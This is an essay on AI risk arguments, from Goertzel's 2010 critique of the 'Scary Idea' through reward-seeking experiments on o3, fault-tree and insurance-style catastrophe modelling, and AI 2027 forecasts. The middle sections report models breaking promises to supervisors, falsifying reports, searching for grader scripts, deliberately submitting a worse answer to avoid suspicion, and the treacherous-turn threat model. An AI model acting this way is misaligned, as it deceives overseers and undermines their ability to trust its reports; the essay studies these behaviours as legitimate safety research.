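A falling loss curve doesn't show what a more capable system will do with its abilities. Many of the programmers who wanted to write AGI thought people would learn this by building early systems and studying them. Ben Goertzel, who was developing the open-source AGI project OpenCog, made the case at length in an October 2010 blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published. He knew the other side well, because the Singularity Institute had helped pay for OpenCog's start in 2008. He was also the institute's director of research for a while, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

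He wrote the post because readers who shared the institute's outlook had swamped the comments on an earlier one. Many told him that creating an AGI without a proof that it would be friendly amounted to killing everybody, and one compared it to "committing the Holocaust".

### The Scary Idea

Goertzel called the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race the "Scary Idea". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but disputed that this was "highly likely", and he complained that nobody had written down a clear argument for the claim. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject, and he put the argument together himself from four beliefs he kept meeting in discussions.

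One argument that AGI would be dangerous was that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this plausible, but later added that it was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. Another argument was that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a rough copy of them would soon drift into having little respect for the originals. He answered that human values had changed throughout history and already took many forms, which suggested that they were fairly robust.

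The remaining beliefs were about a hard takeoff. People at the institute thought a hard takeoff was fairly likely once an AGI reached a certain level, and saw little hope of stopping it. They also thought a takeoff from any design not proved friendly would very probably produce a system that didn't respect people's right to exist. Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but considered it very unlikely before a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would end, which he thought would depend on features of the AGI that researchers still had to identify by experimenting with early systems.

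He granted that the conclusion follows from these beliefs. But someone who already believes that an unproven takeoff nearly always ends badly can reach the conclusion by adding only that a takeoff is likely. The argument therefore depends mainly on the reasons for that belief, and the reason people at the institute usually gave Goertzel was the one about random minds.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a program applies to a physical machine only under assumptions about physics, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a mathematically precise goal. He suspected any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

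Goertzel proposed instead to build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He thought delay would also lead to deaths, because advanced AGI could help cure fatal diseases, and he wrote that if his critics could accuse him of a Holocaust, he could accuse them of killing his grandmother.

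### No time to learn

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute by 2012, conceded in a published exchange of letters that he shared Goertzel's complaint (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). The Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, he wrote, but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments formally and then write up the case for whatever he still believed.

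Goertzel's irritation began with conversations like one in 2010, when Anna Salamon of the institute spoke to a class that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, citing the argument about random minds. When he objected, she replied that the risk was at least not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry, which he did not think was an honest way to argue.

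He was right that these are different claims, but the weaker one can still justify a great deal of caution. Someone who gives a hard takeoff a 50% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if one happens, puts the risk of extinction by that route at 25%. That is far from "almost sure", but it is much higher than the risk most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

One reader on LessWrong, where the dialogue appeared, suggested that the two sides disagreed because the institute's supporters pictured an AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person. Another argued that an AI designed on humanlike principles will probably be humanlike unless something goes wrong. The reply was that it probably won't be humanlike if something is very likely to go wrong. Nobody in 2012 could say how likely such a failure was, and Goertzel wanted to build early systems partly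 to find out.

The main objection to Goertzel's plan, which he had acknowledged in 2010, was that a hard takeoff might leave too little time to learn from early systems. In the institute's view, one of them might improve itself into something lethal first. A commenter on the dialogue argued that the mistake would be permanent. An AI in a hard takeoff would quickly become enormously powerful, and once it understood its own workings and rewrote itself accordingly, its goals would never change again. If those goals left out anything that people value, nobody would be able to correct them.

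The strength of this objection depends on how far AI advances while researchers are learning. Suppose they need six months to find, understand and correct a fault. If ability doubles every two years, the newest systems will be about 1.2 times as capable as the one they studied, and the correction will probably still apply. If ability doubles every month, the newest systems will be 64 times as capable. Goertzel thought slow progress was far more likely until AI reached the human level, so this objection could not persuade him unless someone first settled Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about speed.

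### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's 2014 book gave Goertzel the systematic treatment he had asked for. In a review article that borrows the book's title, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), he found the book more rigorous than anything from the institute, but no more convincing. He complained that Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without saying why. For example, one chapter's title asks whether doom is the default outcome, but the chapter argues only that doom is plausible.

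Bostrom thought that learning from experience would matter a great deal in building AI, but that trial and error had a limited role in working out how to control it. He wrote that in a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, humanity's fate would depend on preparations it had already made. Goertzel objected that this passage assumed the takeoff would go badly.

Bostrom also described a danger that could defeat Goertzel's plan even in a slow takeoff. In what he called a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel replied that researchers could study AIs below human level to learn under what conditions an AI turns on its makers, and whether a good relationship with them makes this less likely.

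Such experiments are more informative when the AI misbehaves. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be sincere or deceptive. A sincere one passes every test of honesty, and a deceptive one passes 95% of them. One pass reduces the chance that the AI is deceptive from 50% to 49%, and 20 independent passes reduce it to 26%. But if a deceptive AI can recognise every test and so pass it, the chance stays at 50% however many it passes. Researchers can learn from good behaviour only in a situation where a deceptive AI would act differently from a sincere one.

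Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, and Muehlhauser said he would go where the formal arguments led. Neither named an observation that would have changed his mind, but their positions imply some tests. Goertzel should have become much more worried if an unimpressive AI had surpassed human ability within weeks, or if early systems had turned on their makers regardless of how people taught them. The institute's supporters should have become less worried if AI had advanced through many stages, with time between them to correct faults, and the corrections had kept working as the systems became more capable.

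The treacherous turn is harder to test because those who fear it expect weak systems to behave well. Catching a weak system cheating supports the view that training can produce the wrong goals. It also shows that a system with the wrong goals can fail to hide them, at least for now.

### Two copies of the same model

In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early example of an agent pursuing the wrong goal. The agent was playing a boat-racing game, and a badly chosen reward led it to drive its boat in circles collecting points, putting reward above other measures of success.

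A decade later, Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, used the boat to distinguish reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means earning high reward by doing something the designers did not intend, as the boat did. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn high reward and acting on it, which the boat's simple program could not do. If a model sees a way to cheat on a programming task but decides against it only because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. In an ordinary test, it looks the same as an honest model.

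Meinke supervised a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI that tried to distinguish models that serve their users from models that seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* summarises the study, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the details (both Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that preferred one thing and users, or OpenAI's leadership, who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. A model that serves its users should do what users want in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader.

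Højmark and colleagues needed two conflicting authorities because an earlier version with only one had failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might use it because it inferred that users would like it too.

The researchers began with matters of style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run and without safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover every pair of authorities and every preference in both directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader's preference more than the earlier ones did. The models' behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and a fictional EU law.

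The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

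Changing what the late version had learned about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with a doubling for the early version. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

Someone who tested only the late copy that had learned to expect a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. That result would have been accurate but a very poor guide to what the model would do under a different grader. The late version had already been breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before the researchers gave it the invented articles to read, so the articles had not taught it to do so.

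To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority and tested whether the method could identify it. It did so for every model on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one measure of style, one of the cheating models shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

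All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps the effect depends on how much reinforcement learning a model receives. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that on a new model nobody could tell a true absence of reward-seeking from a poor set-up.

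The o3 result bears on one doubt about the formal models, namely whether a trained network represents reward at all or merely repeats the behavior that earned it. The late version of o3 acted on what it had learned about its grader, even when it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. This falls far short of the mathematical prediction that a powerful agent would seize control of its reward, and it does not show a treacherous turn. A model may seek the grader's approval as its only aim, or to protect another aim until it is safe to pursue. Bostrom's warning concerns the second case, which the experiment cannot distinguish from the first.

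Other models have already hidden things on a small scale. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also show OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognising a conflict between grader and user as a test, and siding with the user. They picked the second example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Both cases involved only the immediate task, whereas a treacherous turn requires an AI to keep up a pretence for a long time to gain power later.

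### What training selects for

Goertzel had hoped that experiments would lead to a theory, and researchers have begun to work on one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want to identify the pressures that favor unwanted traits so that developers can address the cause. The toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking could start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

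A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can do well at a task either through a narrow habit that works only for that kind of task, or through reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and works for every kind. Each habit starts out 1,024 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training doubles every approach that earns the reward. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, both approaches have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,024 times as common. If the rounds are split evenly between two kinds of task, each habit doubles only ten times and reward-seeking catches up. With four kinds, reward-seeking ends up 32 times as common as any of the habits.

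Doing what the user intended works for every kind of task, so varied training should favour it as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when the grader rewards something the user did not intend. AI companies can therefore reduce the problem by building better graders, though a grader that is right on every task may be as hard to specify as the friendliness Goertzel despaired of defining.

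This research bears on Goertzel's argument with Salamon. He was right that a random mind is the wrong comparison, because training selects some traits over others. But he assumed that deliberate design and teaching would make a friendly result more likely, and training can also select for traits nobody wanted. No one knows whether the framework would still hold for a superintelligence. People choose the tasks and rewards for today's models, but a system that ran its own training could choose them itself.

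### Looking for the grader

Models also try to satisfy their graders when nobody has given them invented articles to read. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, early and late versions of o3 searched for the script that graded them in up to a third of runs. On such tasks, the two versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but chose their final action to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so in some runs a model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

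If equally capable models cheated at very different rates, that would support Goertzel's view that an AI's behaviour depends on details that developers can find and change. But even a low rate is too high where a single failure would be a disaster. A model that cheated in 1% of runs would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. Any measured rate also leaves out the cheating that testers missed, and a superintelligence would presumably be much harder to catch.

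Researchers can sometimes detect what a model leaves unsaid. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. Similar methods might one day expose a deceptive AI that passes every behavioral test, but nobody knows whether they would work on a superintelligence.

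Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had argued that AIs with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Goertzel compared this to a dog assuming that all future superintelligent dogs will mainly want sex, meat and a field to run around in. The Claude Mythos model's unauthorised access to the correct answers gives Bostrom's argument limited support, because the model acquired something useful that nobody had given it. But the access was useful for only one task, and the incident is not evidence that the model wanted to survive or gain power.

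### What building taught, and what it left out

Goertzel was right that there would be early systems to learn from. Many generations of AI were useful, flawed and well below human ability in most respects, and none became a superintelligence overnight. Researchers also learned things they could hardly have worked out in advance. In 2010, for example, no model was capable enough to make it worth comparing two copies given opposite accounts of their grader.

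His guess about what people would build was less accurate. He regarded absurdly literal pursuit of a goal as mainly a fault of AI that maximises reward, and thought a system that absorbed human values by living among people might avoid it. The companies that overtook projects like OpenCog trained their models on vast amounts of human writing, which is closer to his idea than to a mathematical definition of friendliness. But they then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which he had hoped to do without.

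His plan also included a pause for humanity to decide what to do with the theory. In practice, companies have kept building more capable systems while researchers are still trying to explain the older ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Højmark and colleagues published their findings about it 15 months later, a delay that is tolerable only while capabilities grow slowly. By then METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, and had caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

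It is also unclear whether corrections to one system will carry over to the next. Højmark and colleagues worry that training a reward-seeking model not to misbehave may only teach it more about what graders punish. They cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. If this pattern is general, a developer could correct every fault found in testing and still have a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check.

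Nobody has tested, or could safely test, what an AI does when it really could overpower its supervisors. Researchers might come closer by training a weaker model on false documents until it acts as though no one can stop it, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 had learned about its grader. They found no clear sign that their models doubted the invented documents, but they are not sure the method will work on more capable models. Those models may recognise that someone has tampered with their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise have behaved.

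## Scenarios with probabilities and costs attached

Planners have to judge the danger from superintelligence before anyone has observed a superintelligent system. To compare this danger with floods or epidemics, a government needs some idea of how likely it is, how much damage it would do and which precautions would reduce the risk.

### Six conditions

Barrett and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, borrowed a method from nuclear safety in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). Engineers who assess a reactor draw a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the events that could cause it below. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. The accident at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, ASI-PATH, is a machine that improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains enough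 power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

The scenario requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible by this route, someone builds the "seed" AI that starts the process, containment fails, people fail to give the machine safe goals, the machine does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The AND gate is useful to a planner because preventing any one condition prevents the catastrophe. If the other conditions stay the same, halving the chance of one halves the chance of catastrophe, so the planner can look for the one that is cheapest to make less likely. But the others may change. Barrett and Baum pointed out that a seed AI built early would probably improve more slowly, which would make it easier to contain, but its makers would have had less time to work out safe goals. Delay could therefore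 make unsafe goals less likely but a failure of containment more likely.

Barrett and Baum added possible precautions to the tree, such as review boards for risky projects, but no probabilities. They thought these were too uncertain to estimate without much more research, and they treated each condition as either true or false.

Barrett and Baum were even unsure how to draw part of the tree. Developers could build several safety measures into a seed AI before launch, such as goals that don't change as it improves, or openness to correction. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one measure would be enough or all would be necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose there are four measures, each with an independent 30% chance of failing. If any one is enough, safety fails only if all four do, and the chance of that is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If all four are necessary, the chance of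 failure is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. A better estimate of the 30% would hardly narrow that gap, so researchers would first have to find out how the measures work together.

### A bomb in Atlanta

A fault tree can include a branch marked "other", but an analyst can't estimate the chance of something nobody has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to shrink that branch. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with those for past disasters, publishes the result and writes another story. Decision-makers use the totals to choose which risks to reduce.

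The US government already does part of this by requiring insurers, under its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, to estimate what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. The instructions give the street corner, its coordinates and the wind speed. Insurers must estimate the property damage, the lost business and the claims for injured workers.

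An insurer can use that much detail to look up which of its policies cover buildings in the path of the caesium. The detail doesn't help with probability, because the chance of a bomb at that corner at that minute is practically zero. An underwriter who wants a yearly rate has to decide what wider class of events the story represents, perhaps a radioactive bomb in any large American city. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know which details are enough for such an inference. The Atlanta instructions, as they quote them, concern only losses, so they are a good precedent for costing an imagined disaster but not for estimating how often it will happen.

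### Working out the expected loss

The simplest version of their mathematics is a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Disasters happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, and each causes a loss *Z* that can vary in size. If *N*(*t*) disasters have happened by time *t*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

The expected loss per year is *λ* times the average loss per disaster.

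An analyst who relies only on the record estimates *λ* by dividing the number of disasters by the number of years. If there have been none, the expected loss is zero, however much damage a disaster would do. Now suppose the storytellers write two scenarios. The underwriters give one a 0.5% chance per year and a loss of $200 billion, and the other a 2% chance and a loss of $10 billion. (These figures are only an illustration.) The expected loss becomes

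0.005 × $200 billion + 0.02 × $10 billion = $1.2 billion a year

The rarer, $200 billion disaster accounts for $1 billion of this. If its true rate is ten times higher than the underwriters think, the total is $10.2 billion, and if it is ten times lower, the total is $0.3 billion. The same errors in the rate of the smaller disaster would change the total only to $3 billion or $1.02 billion. A planner who can pay for one more study should probably study the rate of the rarer disaster.

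It would take a long time to correct such an error from experience. At the underwriters' rates, the chance of 30 years without either disaster is e^(−0.75), or about 47%. If the larger disaster has a 5% annual rate, it is e^(−2.1), or about 12%. Thirty years without either disaster would therefore be only about four times as likely at the underwriters' rates.

Planners can also use the model to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Halving the rate of the $10 billion disaster saves an expected $100 million a year, so it is worth doing for $50 million. For this purpose, Carpenter and his co-authors want stories with at least one step at which someone could have prevented the loss. In their example, a terrorist gets an AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A government could make a simple if-then commitment to watch for such requests to the AI and check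 laboratories' supplies when it finds one.

Carpenter and colleagues also derived how much an analyst who never speculates will underestimate the danger. If this analyst would notice each imagined disaster with probability *π* without speculating, the estimate leaves out a share 1 − *π* of the expected loss. With *π* = 0.3, that is $840 million of the $1.2 billion. But this shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true expected loss, and the main argument assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they have set both rates ten times too high, the true expected loss is $120 million, and an analyst who ignored the exercise and answered "zero" is closer to it than the underwriters are.

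### Storytellers and underwriters

Someone who has spent weeks working out how a disaster could happen will probably find it easy to believe, so Carpenter and colleagues want independent underwriters, who can read the finished story sceptically and give it a rate close to zero. If only the storytellers are too anxious, the procedure will calm people down. If the underwriters are too anxious as well, one inflated estimate can push the total past the level at which a regulator would delay or ban AI.

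Separate teams are useful only if the underwriters have their own knowledge of the risk. Insurers know a great deal about damaged buildings and interrupted business, but very little about whether a superintelligent machine would turn on its makers. To set a rate for that, they would probably consult the same few researchers who had helped to write the story, so the two teams would not be independent.

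Human extinction is an even harder case. If each of eight billion lives counts as a loss of $10 million, the total is $80,000 trillion. A chance of one in a million per year then adds $80 billion to the expected annual loss, nearly 70 times as much as the two earlier scenarios together. A chance of one in a billion adds only $80 million. Nobody has the evidence to tell these two rates apart, so the largest item in the budget would be almost arbitrary. Carpenter and his co-authors warned regulators not to impose the strictest rules merely because an exercise had resulted in the end of the world. They sensibly advised considering how people would respond to the danger as well, but that doesn't establish the annual chance of extinction.

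Carpenter and his co-authors also listed ways in which real disasters may differ from their model. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and damage to a power grid may spread to the financial system. They suggested keeping some scenarios secret, because publishing them might teach attackers something or show a hostile AI which kinds of behaviour people are watching for. Secrecy would, however, make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

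### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), includes dates but no costs. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and creates a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the superintelligence kills everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a fairly successful scenario in 2021.

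Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated trends, consulted experts and ran tabletop exercises in which people played the main actors. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and added the hopeful ending after finishing the other. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style. The team was open about how much of the scenario was guesswork.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepted that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even when a particular one was unlikely. The title caused some confusion, because the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI when they published, but their median dates were later. A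 forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030.

The sharpest criticism was of the timeline model behind the story. The model relied heavily on time horizons, which measure the longest tasks an AI can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that the model gave a lot of weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Titotal argued that this curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the result.

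An example shows why the curve matters so much. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings will then fit into 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. An AI that can do one-hour tasks needs 11 doublings, or 34 months, to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, a year's work for one person. An AI that can do only 3.5-second tasks needs 21 doublings, or 45 months. Starting with tasks a thousand times shorter therefore delays the result by less than a year, whereas the delay would be more than four years if every doubling took five months.

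The forecasters later acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared and replaced the model. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

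FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timeline forecast, expected superhuman programming to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The story followed the faster estimate, and readers who didn't open the supporting research would not have known how far apart the two estimates were.

### Eighteen months of revisions

The authors' forecasts moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that they now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The early 2030s was Lifland's estimate for autonomous programming and Kokotajlo's was 2029, but the newspaper attributed a single view to the group. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved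 Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

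They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI. A pace of 2, compared with the 1.2 expected without AI, means that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the factor of 1.7, and in half of these a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic, including its employees' reports of how much AI helps them. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Treating 1.7 as exact also makes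 the forecast depend on the few simulations that were least likely under the model.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the group was right to move its dates earlier, but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Both estimates are high enough to matter to a planner. The revisions show how uncertain the date is better than any single forecast does, because in ten months the same people, using mostly the same methods, moved some of their dates by two years or more.

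### How the dated claims stand

In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the speed in the story. By July, with more data, they thought the figure was about 75%. At 65%, the rapid takeoff that the story places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

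The score depends on the averaging method. Results were averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the score. The median of the individual predictions was 84%.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of programming skill by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
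| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project's scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year at the end of 2026. Anthropic had already passed that figure by September. In February, the project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. It told a critic at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, it considered the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. This measure went from behind to ahead in nine months, partly because the project revised its estimate of the starting point, so it isn't yet a reliable way to track progress against the scenario.

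Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by *MIT Technology Review*, which found *AI 2027* largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, programming and hacking, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory effects. A tracker described in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* gives each claim its own page with the evidence for and against. Its author uses AI agents to collect the evidence and approves every change of status by hand. He also compares his judgements with the AI Futures Project's own grades, so the tracker is not completely independent of the project.

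The linguist Emily Bender called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". It is fiction, but it includes 15 numbers that its authors later graded in public, which few works of fiction do. Its greater weakness is that those numbers cover only the opening chapters, while its most important claims are about 2027 and later. A correct forecast of a company's revenue is very little evidence about whether a superintelligence will hide its goals. The people who wrote the story also produced most of the forecasts and the official grades, whereas Carpenter and his co-authors would have divided these three jobs among different people.

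### From "if" to "then"

A reader can follow a story like this month by month and forget that it began with an assumption. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described that mistake in *If and Then* (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Ethicists would say that *if* a technology became possible, it would have certain consequences, and *then* discuss those consequences as though they needed attention now, treating a possibility as a fact. Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people were wasting it on incredible futures while real developments went unexamined.

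Probabilities help with the first complaint. The planner budgets $1 billion a year for the imagined $200 billion disaster because its cost is multiplied by its chance of happening in a given year. Probabilities don't help with the second complaint, since writing the scenarios and estimating their costs still takes time that experts could spend studying something already happening.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that keeping speculative cases out of ethical debate would leave society badly prepared for the future. She also thought that concern should go where it does most to protect or promote what is valuable, rather than automatically to the most realistic problems. In her view, people can't work out where that is without examining some unlikely cases.

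Roache had the better principle, but it doesn't always justify putting the distant future first. If $100 million could prevent either $500 million of fraud that people are already committing with AI or an expected $300 million of damage from an imagined disaster, by her rule the money should go to stopping the fraud. Nordmann's doubts about nanotechnology have also held up well, since the molecular assemblers whose ethics someone might have studied in 2007 still don't exist.

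Experiments can partly test whether speculation crowds out present problems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, which seems less scarce than Nordmann thought. But the experiment didn't test how research grants or ministers' time are divided, and money or time given to one problem is unavailable for another.

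### Planning for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed a different rule in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can put useful probabilities on catastrophes that have no precedent. They therefore want governments to prefer measures that would help across many possible futures, an aim they call resilience. Their examples include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and strengthening the defences of likely targets.

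Narayanan and Kapoor opposed restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, which some people recommend as a way to keep dangerous systems under control. They thought this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They also recognised that some resilience measures, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, should help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

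A planner who favours measures that help whether or not superintelligence is near must still estimate how likely it is when the options conflict. Suppose that restricting AI to a few companies is worth 100 units if superintelligence is near and does 20 units of harm if it isn't, while better defences are worth 10 units in either case. If the planner can choose only one, the restriction has the higher expected value when the chance that superintelligence is near is above 25%. Someone who chooses the defences because they help in both futures is acting as though the chance were below 25%.

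*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* group's reply, argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. Later that year, members of the group wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that it would stop being one if companies built and deployed strong AGI in the near future. They also agreed that governments should require more openness from AI companies and hire people who understand the technology. Some measures therefore help across many futures, and people with very different forecasts can support them.

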